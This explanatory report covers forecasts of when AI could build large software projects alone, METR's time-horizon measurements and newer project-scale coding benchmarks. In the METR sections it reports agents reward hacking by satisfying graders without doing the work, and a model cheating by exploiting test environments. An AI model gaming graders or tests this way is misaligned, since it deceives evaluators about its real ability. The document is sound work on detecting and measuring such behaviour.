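# How soon AI could build large software projects on its own: measurements and forecasts

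## What autonomous software engineering means

Autonomous software engineering is the building and maintenance of computer programs by AI systems without a person directing each step. The closest existing example is the coding agent, which is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text and code to generate more) that runs in a loop with tools. The model reads files, edits the code, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again, until it judges the task finished or its budget runs out. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. It makes little difference on small tasks but matters a good deal on large ones, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once.

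How soon AI agents could build large systems alone depends on what "build" and "alone" mean, and forecasters use both words quite differently.

### From fixing a bug to keeping a system alive

The easiest job on a retailer's ordering system is fixing a bug. If the program subtracts a discount twice, an engineer finds the faulty lines, corrects them and runs a test to confirm the repair. Adding a feature, such as payment in a second currency, is harder because it means changing the code for prices, invoices, refunds and reports across many files. Building a whole project from a specification is harder still. An example is a warehouse program whose every behaviour somebody has already written down. The next level is deciding what to build and how to structure it, with no document yet to check the result against. The system then has to keep working for years while tax rules change, suppliers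 withdraw components and the original engineers leave.

The upper part of this ladder is the work of a software architect, who decides how to divide the system into parts, what each part may assume about the others, which database holds the authoritative record of an order, and which requests to refuse. Few of these choices look right or wrong when they are made. A bad division can pass every test and still make each later change slow and risky. The architect also talks to the people who want the software, who are often unsure exactly what they want, and is responsible when the system fails.

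*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the widely read scenario AI 2027, describes a series of increasingly difficult software projects. The first are month-long projects that change at most 10,000 lines of code, with clear instructions and unit tests (small automatic checks on parts of a program). The next change more than 20,000 lines in a codebase of over 500,000. The third level removes the tests and gives only a vague description of what the project should deliver, and the fourth adds work across several codebases that must fit together. Forecasters estimated how many months of AI progress, at the 2024 pace, each step would take. Lifland gave 3 months for the larger codebase and 6 for the loss of tests and clear instructions. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave 11 and about 18, while Jurkovic gave 3 for both. These estimates are extremely uncertain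 (Lifland's 6 months has an 80% range of 0.8 to 45), so the exact figures matter little, but most of these forecasters thought vagueness was a bigger obstacle than size.

Ease of checking explains much of this. A task is verifiable if a computer can check quickly and automatically whether it was done correctly, for example by running tests. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes how agents take advantage of this by first writing a set of tests, then putting huge amounts of effort into improving their program against them. A poor decision rarely ruins the project, since the next test run exposes it. Verifiable tasks also help in training, because an AI company can have a model practise on them in bulk.

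The Redwood piece describes a trial of a scaffold on two easily checked projects that might take people 3 to 30 person-years. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, but the code was of low quality. Because the agents set poor priorities and tended to stop too early, a person spent an hour or two writing guidance on goals, metrics and infrastructure, and gave occasional reminders. When the same set-up was used to improve a piece of AI research that was already well optimised, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, limited mostly by a lack of good ideas. This was one person's informal trial on undisclosed tasks, but the contrast fits the explanation. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting advanced AI.

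### Ability, choice and practice

Three gaps remain between today's AI agents and a software company without engineers, and discussions often conflate them. The first is ability, or whether AI can do the work at all. The second is choice, or whether a company would prefer to do without its engineers after weighing cost, speed and reliability. The third is practice, or whether companies actually do without them, which also depends on contracts, law, habit and managers' trust.

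Evidence about one distance can mislead about another. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) calls the usual approach to anticipating automation, building ever more complex benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), fundamentally flawed. AI can also be very useful without being able to work independently. Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, compares this to farming, where yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines but by 100% without people, because tractors do not farm by themselves. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive.

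Cotra distinguishes three thresholds for any line of work. At adequacy, machines can make at least some progress with no people involved, even if with great difficulty. At parity, losing the machines would hurt the work more than losing the people, although people may still be better at many important subtasks. At supremacy, removing the people would raise output, as it already would in chess, where a human partner makes the computer play worse.

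### The milestones forecasters use

The Automated Coder (AC) is, in effect, parity for programming. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the forecasting group behind AI 2027, defines it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This only compares how much the company would lose in each case, so a company past that point may well keep all its engineers. For modelling, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) adds a working test of whether the AI alone, using 5% of the company's computing power, would get as much coding done as the human coders would without any AI.

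The superhuman coder of the AI 2027 scenario is a stronger notion. Lifland and Jurkovic define it as an AI system that a company could use 5% of its computing power to run as agents, with 30 times as many agents as the company has human research engineers. Each agent would on average finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 200 research engineers could therefore run 6,000 agents, each doing in a day what takes the best engineer a month. The tasks include implementing experiments but exclude thinking of them or ranking them. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, a sceptical response, accepts that exclusion but objects that even a single assigned project takes a lot of prioritising and communication among teammates.

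Forecasters are also interested in the automation of AI research and development as a whole, because AI could then speed up its own improvement. This requires research taste as well as coding ability. Research taste is judgement about which experiments to run and what to learn from them. The AI Futures Project defines a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) as an Automated Coder whose research taste also matches that of a staff made up entirely of researchers as good as the company's best.

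Other authors define the same milestone by how much people would still add. Cotra once set the threshold at a slowdown of less than 25% if the leading company fired its whole technical staff, but calls that figure arbitrary. The Redwood Research forecaster uses about 5%. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, requires a system that can do research without human involvement and could plausibly build its own successor. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), METR, which measures AI abilities, uses the share of tasks that AI can do.

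These thresholds are further apart than they look. METR's model assumes that people work only on the tasks AI cannot do, and that those tasks determine how fast the work gets done. If AI can do a fraction *f* of the tasks, the same amount of human labour produces 1/(1 − *f*) times as much, which is twice as much at 50%, ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. In this model automation approaches 100% without reaching it. Someone who accepted the model would expect a hundredfold gain in the 2030s, but would have to answer "never" if asked when research will have no tasks left for people.

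The broadest milestones extend beyond software. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked about commercially available AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation; the last row of the table gives the exact conditions. The AI Futures Project's Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) must be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes still more capable AI, which is more skilled than the most capable humans and runs as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

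| Milestone, from least to most demanding | Condition | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Research direction, and any coding at which people remain better |
| Superhuman coder | On 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 agents per human research engineer, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer | Thinking of experiments and ranking them |
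| Near-total automation of AI research and development | AI does the coding and supplies the research judgement; losing all the people would slow progress only a little, or AI can do over 99% of the tasks | A small remainder, or nothing in the strictest version |
| AI that outperforms professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than 5 times the cost of human labour | Physical work, and up to a tenth of the other tasks |

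The order is only rough. A SAR does not have to be 30 times as fast as anyone, so a company could in principle have one before it had a superhuman coder.

Suppose two people hold exactly the beliefs of the Redwood Research forecaster, and a journalist asks both when AI will "take over AI research". One takes this to mean parity and says early 2031. The other takes it to mean AI that matches top experts at everything and says roughly the middle of 2034. Their answers are more than three years apart only because they define the milestone differently. According to Planned Obsolescence, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast for people who expect powerful AI within a few years. In Filan's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, when the interviewer asked what lay behind the prediction of superhuman AI in 2027, Lifland first asked which kind of superhuman AI was meant.

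### How to read a forecast

A median forecast is the date that a forecaster thinks is as likely to be too early as too late. It is a weaker claim than "this will happen in that year", and the range around it is often more informative. In December 2025, Lifland's median for full coding automation was mid-2032 (Lifland has since moved it earlier). Lifland saw a one in ten chance that the milestone would come before mid-2027 (the 10th percentile) and a one in ten chance that it would come after 2085, if at all (the 90th percentile). That range extends five years before the median and more than fifty years after it. Most forecasts in this field are similarly lopsided, because there are many ways for a technology to take much longer than expected and only a limited period in which it could arrive early.

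With this shape, the most likely year falls before the median. This difference caused confusion over AI 2027. According to a reply in *Comments on AI 2027*, the timelines forecasters each considered 2027 roughly the most likely year for a superhuman coder, but their medians were 2028, 2030 and 2033.

Subtracting one median date from another is also an unreliable way to estimate the time between two milestones. Suppose two consecutive stages each independently take 2 years with probability 60% and 10 years with probability 40%. Each stage has a median length of 2 years, but both finish within 4 years only 36% of the time, and the median date for finishing both is year 12. Subtraction would give 10 years for the second stage, five times its true median. The Redwood Research forecaster's medians for research parity and top-expert AI are about 3.5 years apart for a similar reason, although the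 forecaster expects the step between them to take around 1.75 years if parity comes before 2035.

A conditional forecast applies only if something else is true. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that the professional-level AI described above exists. If that happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore closer to 40% than 50%, and the date with even odds falls some years later. This calculation is approximate because it multiplies the medians of separate answers. Conditions about the pace of development are easier to overlook. The AI Futures Project stated in August 2026 that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. A reader who accepts the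 rest of the forecast but expects such intervention should add time to those dates.

### Where coding agents stand

To follow progress over years, forecasters need a scale that still measures improvement after models master a particular test. One is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a stated success rate. Another is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the leading score at 161 and the rate of increase at 15 points a year. In the project's model, each tenfold increase in training computation adds the same number of points, so scores can be compared by their difference but not by their ratio, and a model at 160 is not twice as capable as one at 80. Forecasters also have to estimate which jobs a model with a given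 score can do, because the index does not measure this directly.

As of December 2026, coding agents often finish well-specified programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they can do months of work where good tests exist. Estimates of how much they speed up engineers vary. In the August update, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, estimated a factor of two at AI companies. Anthropic staff surveyed in April gave an average estimate of four, and a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considers too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In the experience of the Redwood Research forecaster, AI's taste and judgement improve substantially more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks. FutureSearch (2026) notes that, according to the October model card for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon, the model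 has not reached the company's threshold for automating machine-learning research. People still decide what large systems should be and remain responsible for them.

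## How the length of task an AI can complete is measured

Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* in March 2025, and forecasters have relied on it heavily since. They usually quote the 50% horizon, the length of task at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time. The scale has no upper limit in principle, because METR can always add longer tasks, but long tasks are scarce, and by the spring of 2026 the best models had nearly exhausted them.

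### From tasks to a curve

METR first assembles a suite of tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a success criterion that a program can check, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The January 2026 suite has 228 tasks, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours. One task from the original paper, speeding up a Python program by using a graphics processor, takes a specialist about eight hours.

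Every task also has to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could finish them in an hour. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system in which each repair reveals the next fault, so the steps have to be done in order.

METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks, and times them. They get broadly the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does (two hours and eight hours give four hours, not five). If nobody has finished a task, or METR has not asked anyone to try it, a researcher estimates the time, sometimes after consulting an expert.

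Next comes the agent. METR tries the model on a small separate set of tasks to choose a suitable scaffold and to remove failures that have nothing to do with ability. It then starts six independent runs on every task in the main suite, each with a limit on time and on the amount of text the model may process, and records a pass or a fail for each. (An analysis that METR published in March 2026 gives eight runs as typical, so the number has evidently varied.)

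Agents sometimes pass a task by satisfying the grader without doing the work, which is known as reward hacking. A single undetected case on a long task can noticeably raise the result. METR looks for such runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious ones and decide the final score. The whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks per model.

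The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula in terms of logarithms. Written without them, the probability *p* that an agent succeeds at a task of length *t* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

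Each agent has its own *h* and β, and METR picks the pair that makes the observed passes and failures most probable. If *t* equals *h*, the fraction *t*/*h* is 1 and the probability of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. Many tasks are variants of one another, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 similar tasks therefore counts as four tasks.

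Solving the formula for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

At 80% the term in the first bracket is 1/0.8 − 1, or a quarter, so an agent with a slope of exactly 1 has an 80% horizon one quarter as long as its 50% horizon. Real slopes have tended to be flatter. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's original results for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which fit a slope of about 0.8. With that slope, the exponent 1/β is 1.25, and a quarter to the power of 1.25 is about 0.177. Multiplying this by 137 minutes gives 24 minutes, which matches the published 25 apart from rounding in the slope.

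The same curve gives GPT-5 about a 27% chance of completing an eight-hour task. It also gives a 99% horizon of under half a minute, but that figure is unreliable because it depends on a handful of failures on trivial tasks, so METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one properly would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones would be enough to ruin the measurement.

### What the hours refer to

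A horizon of eight hours describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, measured by how long they take a person. It doesn't mean that the agent can work alone for eight hours. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people, partly because they often write the code in one go and have less to look up. One agent might finish an eight-hour task in a morning, while another might run all night on a one-hour task and fail.

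The contractors METR times are also new to the code, and METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Suppose a change to a billing program takes its regular maintainer an hour but takes a newcomer a day, mostly spent finding out how the program works. On METR's scale this is a one-day task, but an agent that does it saves the maintainer only an hour. An eight-hour horizon is therefore worth much less than an employee's working day to a company whose engineers know their own systems.

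A 50% success rate on tasks of a given length means something between succeeding every time on half of them and having an even chance on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so trying again helps only with the tasks that had mixed results.

A horizon measured on software tasks also does not apply to other kinds of work. In a follow-up study, METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons themselves were very different in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

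### The measurements

METR found in its March 2025 paper that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A steady exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date). However, most of the tasks behind this calculation took people eight hours or less, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes, and the models' horizons were approaching that length.

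In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of the measurement, with 73 new tasks, 15 removed and 53 revised. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR made new estimates for 14 models, and the table shows five of them, along with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which followed in February. The ranges in brackets are confidence intervals. METR calculates them by repeatedly drawing random samples of its tasks and runs, then refitting the curve to each sample, so they mainly reflect how much the estimate depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite.

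| Model | 50% horizon, original suite | 50% horizon, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 minutes (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 minutes (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes (28 to 94) | 60 minutes (32 to 106) |
| o3 | 94 minutes (48 to 165) | 121 minutes (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours (1.1 to 4.7) | 3.6 hours (2.0 to 8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours (1.8 to 21) | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12) |
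| Claude Opus 4.6 | not measured | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 66) |

In March 2026, METR corrected its fitting procedure after finding that one term had made every curve slightly too flat. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In the table, the figure for Opus 4.6 includes this correction, but the other figures predate it.

The estimated doubling time for the whole period since 2019 was unchanged at 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months. For models released since 2023, the estimate fell from 165 days to 131 (with an interval of 107 to 161), and for those released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by between three and four in a year, one of 131 days by about seven, and one of 89 days by about 17. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the horizon has recently grown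 by a factor of ten a year, compared with about three before 2024.

The models were the same in both versions, but the recent trend got steeper because the new suite lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. Two versions of GPT-4 lost 35% and 57% of their horizons, while GPT-5 gained 55%. METR also switched to different software for running the tests at the same time, but the differences were small when it ran several models on both systems, so most of the change came from the tasks. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and it had no strict rule for choosing them. A measured doubling time therefore depends on which tasks the evaluators managed to collect as well as on AI progress.

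### Why the suite ran out

Most of the information about an agent's horizon comes from tasks that it sometimes passes and sometimes fails. For a model with a horizon of 12 hours, these are tasks of several hours to several days, and version 1.1 has few of them. It has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, none over 30 hours. METR had measured human times for only five of these, and the other 26 lengths are estimates. Adding more long tasks is slow and expensive, since timing three people on a 40-hour task takes three person-weeks of work even if all of them finish.

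The effect shows in the interval for Opus 4.6, whose upper end is more than 12 times its lower end. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) does not take the 12-hour figure literally, despite working at METR and regarding its software tasks as among the best available. The benchmark is nearly saturated, which makes it very hard to tell strong models apart. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

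Small changes in the data can move a result in this range, as METR found when it checked its estimate for Opus 4.6. The model occasionally failed very easy tasks. Under the logistic formula, such failures are nearly impossible for a strong model, so fitting the curve to them flattens all of it, and a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. When METR replaced the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes with a perfect record, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

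Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public had a still larger effect, cutting the horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes. Four or five tasks can account for almost five hours of horizon, and almost all of the drop came from a few machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done far better than its predecessor. It is more likely that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation problems than that it had seen the answers in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them.

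METR also tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve. For Opus 4.6, the resulting estimates differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon, and most gave a lower 50% horizon than the official method. The version that best predicted results on unseen tasks was simpler than the official method and used a single slope for all models. All the estimates stay within the official confidence interval, mostly because it is so wide.

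### When a model cheats

Cheating can also make the measurement unreliable. A model cheats when it exploits flaws in the test environment, or uses methods that the task forbids, to get a better score. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold, and the model's result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs with cheating.

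METR usually counts them as failures, which gave a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. The highest figure is over 20 times the lowest. At one doubling every 131 days, the horizon would take more than a year and a half to grow that much.

Each treatment has a drawback. Counting a run with cheating as a failure can make the model look weaker than it is, because the model might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding such runs removes several results on long tasks, which would have fixed the position of the curve, and this is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours. The rate of cheating may also depend on the prompts in the scaffold and the wording of the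 tasks, so the same model could get a different result under another evaluator's instructions.

METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, though METR reports changing no conclusions as a result.

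### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 METR published results from an extended suite of tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose title continues that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The models still fell short of people on the few new tasks that call for judgement.

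Growth continued on tasks that a program can check. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That rate, a tenfold increase per year, is slightly faster than the doubling about every four months in the earlier chart. A working week of 40 hours is a little under two doublings from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, although the two figures come from different task suites and are only loosely comparable.

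The extended suite solves the shortage of long tasks, but the task lengths are less certain because most of the human times are estimates. METR had earlier compared such estimates with measured times and found that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the measured time. If the new estimates are about as accurate, a task listed at 40 hours could quite easily take 10 hours or 160. These errors partly cancel out over many tasks, unless people tend to misjudge week-long tasks in the same direction, which would be hard to notice with few measured times at that length.

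### Is human time a good yardstick?

Even measured times are noisy. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. This noise probably inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Some tasks have the longest recorded times partly because someone worked slowly or guessed too high, so their true lengths are likely to be somewhat shorter. METR tried to estimate the size of the effect by adding more noise to the data, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to data with no noise. For Opus 4.6 the corrected horizon was 25% to 40% lower, but METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. In a cruder test, METR capped every task at eight hours, which lowered recent horizons by only 10% to 15%.

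Other errors instead make the horizons too short. METR averages only the times of successful attempts, so if three out of five people give up on a task, the times of the other two make it look easier than it is. When ErnestScribbler (2026) took the failed attempts into account in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

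This is reassuring for forecasters, who depend more on the trend than on the level. If every horizon is wrong by the same factor of 2.3, the line on the chart shifts but its slope stays the same, and at 3.6 months per doubling the error amounts to a little over four months of progress. The slope itself would be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger contractors. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short compared with those for short tasks, and the horizon would be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

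The time a task takes people may be a poor guide to how hard it is for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and estimated the relation from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere the curve is close to METR's straight line. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

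Some of the rapid growth in the horizon from 2023 until Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have come from models crossing a range in which extra minutes added little difficulty. In version 1.1, the first GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one of an hour. That is about four doublings, three of them in the flat stretch. This cannot explain the later growth. Over about a year, the horizon rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to twelve for Opus 4.6, entirely in the range where Fithian's curve is close to a straight line. If anything, the correction makes recent progress look more impressive relative to earlier progress.

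Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that no measure of AI capability has a proper scale. One extra degree on a thermometer is always the same amount of extra heat, but nobody has shown that one more doubling of the time horizon, or one more point on a benchmark, is always the same amount of extra ability. It therefore means little to say that AI is improving exponentially or that a new model is a big leap. This seems right about ability, and it is a good reason to distrust arguments based only on the shape of the chart. But a forecaster doesn't need a unit of ability. Hours of human work matter to an employer whether or not they measure ability, and whether agents that could do one-hour tasks last year can do twelve-hour tasks now is a factual question. The lack of a scale becomes a problem again when a forecaster has to decide how long a horizon is enough to replace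 a team of programmers, which the chart does not show.

The most practical objection is that METR's tasks are too unlike real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons based on METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about their employees' use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on real tasks was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons based on the chart were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

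Those longer figures are estimates converted from a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not METR measurements, so part of the gap could come from the conversion. Naam also responds to critics who point out that some of the tasks employees assign may be impossible. If more than a fifth of them are, no agent can reach an 80% success rate, however capable it is. Still, OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on the tasks its employees give them than on METR's original suite, and METR has long described its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, and a gap of 30 or 40 times is within that range. Naam's comparison is therefore strong evidence against taking a one-week horizon to mean that an AI can do a week of an employee's work, but it does not show that METR has measured its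 own tasks wrongly.

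## Benchmarks that ask for whole projects

Until recently, the standard test of a coding agent was fixing a single bug. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report bugs. The projects' maintainers had already resolved each report, and the benchmark includes the code change that fixed it. The agent receives the text of the report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix.

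The agent gets credit only if its fix passes every test in two hidden sets. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the fault is fixed. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the original repair, so they catch changes that break something else. In 2024 OpenAI had expert engineers check 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies began reporting scores on it with most new models.

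### Why bug fixes stopped being informative

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for abandoning the benchmark in February, when the best score was 80.9%. The first is faulty tests. Engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests require implementation details that the problem description doesn't mention. For example, one set imports a function called get_annotation, so a correct repair without a function of that name fails. Other tests check behaviour beyond what the description asks for. In one case, the original code change fixed three bugs and the tests check all three, but the description given to the agent covers only one.

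The second reason is contamination, which means that the problems or their solutions were in a model's training data. OpenAI tested models from three companies, and all of them could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these problems require a parameter that the problem text does not explicitly specify, and GPT-5.2 identified in its written reasoning the later version of the software that introduced it.

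Scores have since risen much further. R&D World (2026) lists 95.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June. The audit found faults in about 82 of the 500 problems, and Fable 5 failed only about 25, so it must have passed at least 57 of the faulty ones. Some faulty problems can still be solved, and a model can sometimes guess what the tests require. But the audit found no fault in roughly 84% of the problems, and gains above that score are weak evidence of greater skill at fixing bugs.

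OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro, released in 2025, as a replacement. It has 1,865 problems in several programming languages, and OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of contamination in it. By June 2026, Fable 5 had already scored 80.0%, compared with 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 58.6% for GPT-5.5.

Results on private code are lower. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (September 2026) describes ten tasks set on licensed code that real businesses run, such as correcting bills, calculating taxes and migrating customers. Claude Fable 5.1, a later version of the same model, came first with 38.8%. Ten tasks are a small sample, and they may be harder than those in SWE-bench Pro, so contamination may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result suggests that an agent that solves 80% of public problems may not do as well on a company's own code.

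### A release instead of a repair

The newer benchmarks set much larger tasks. A typical human solution changes about 33 lines of code in SWE-bench Verified and about 107 in SWE-bench Pro. *RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes its tasks from 115 version upgrades of 17 open-source projects. The median upgrade changes about 3,700 lines across 51 files.

One of these tasks is to upgrade Optuna from version 3.6 to 4.0. Optuna is a Python library that looks for good settings for a program, such as a machine-learning model, by running many trials and comparing the results. Its developers released the two versions 164 days apart, and the reference solution changes 7,794 lines in 164 files.

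The agent receives version 3.6 and a written roadmap. Xu and colleagues delete later versions from the project's history and block access to the original repository, so that the agent cannot look up the answer. The roadmap has five targets:

- finish the tools for storing files that trials produce;
- move a storage system to a new public location, while the old names keep working but give a warning;
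- make the choice of the best trial respect the user's constraints;
- add two components that help decide when further trials are no longer worthwhile;
- add a check for whether a grid search has tried every combination.

The roadmap specifies the required behavior in detail. For example, a user may want the most accurate model that fits in a computer's memory. Trial A has an error rate of 5% but needs too much memory, while trial B has an error rate of 8% and fits. Version 3.6 would return A as the best trial. The upgraded version must return B, and if no trial satisfies the constraints, it must raise a specific type of error. The roadmap also says that trials with no recorded constraint values count as violations.

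After at most two hours, separate tests check each target. Each target is weighted by complexity, and the task counts as resolved only if all five pass. If an agent completed everything except the two stopping components, with a combined weight of 0.3, it would earn a partial score of 0.7, but the task would not count as resolved.

Optuna's maintainers had already decided which features to build, what to call them and which old behaviour to preserve. Those decisions are a large part of an architect's work, and the agent doesn't have to make them. RoadmapBench therefore measures how well an agent can build a fully specified release, which involves much more than fixing a bug but much less than running a project.

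Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 13 models, resolving 39.1% of the tasks with an average partial score of 0.69. The weakest model resolved 5.2%. Success fell as upgrades grew larger. Claude resolved 48% of the upgrades that touched the fewest files and 19% of those that touched the most. Averaged across models, targets that fix a bug passed 64% of the time and targets that create a new component passed 36% of the time, so a benchmark made up of bug fixes would have overstated the models' ability.

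Flaws in the benchmark caused some of the early failures. During construction, 45 of the 115 tasks needed repairs for problems such as incomplete instructions or overly strict tests. After the repairs, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 19.1% to 30.4% with no change to the model. A project-scale benchmark that is checked less carefully can make agents look much weaker than they are.

### Weeks of expert work

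*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets 20 tasks that would take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. Eight involve reproducing or extending existing software. One of these is to write a C compiler, and another is to rewrite Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, whose reference version has about 216,000 lines. Five involve building working copies of well-known products, including a spreadsheet and a chat service. The rest are machine-learning and optimisation problems. The agent receives a description of the desired result, a starting environment and usually some visible tests. It has a time limit of between 2 and 10 hours but isn't told what the limit is.

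The hidden checks vary with the task. The new C compiler must produce programs that behave the same as those from an established compiler on about 900 examples. The Kubernetes rewrite must pass at least 3,000 tests and fail none. For the chat service, a separate AI agent also tries to use the finished application in a browser, and the lower of the two results counts. One submission passed all the checks on its server, but new users could not get past the registration window.

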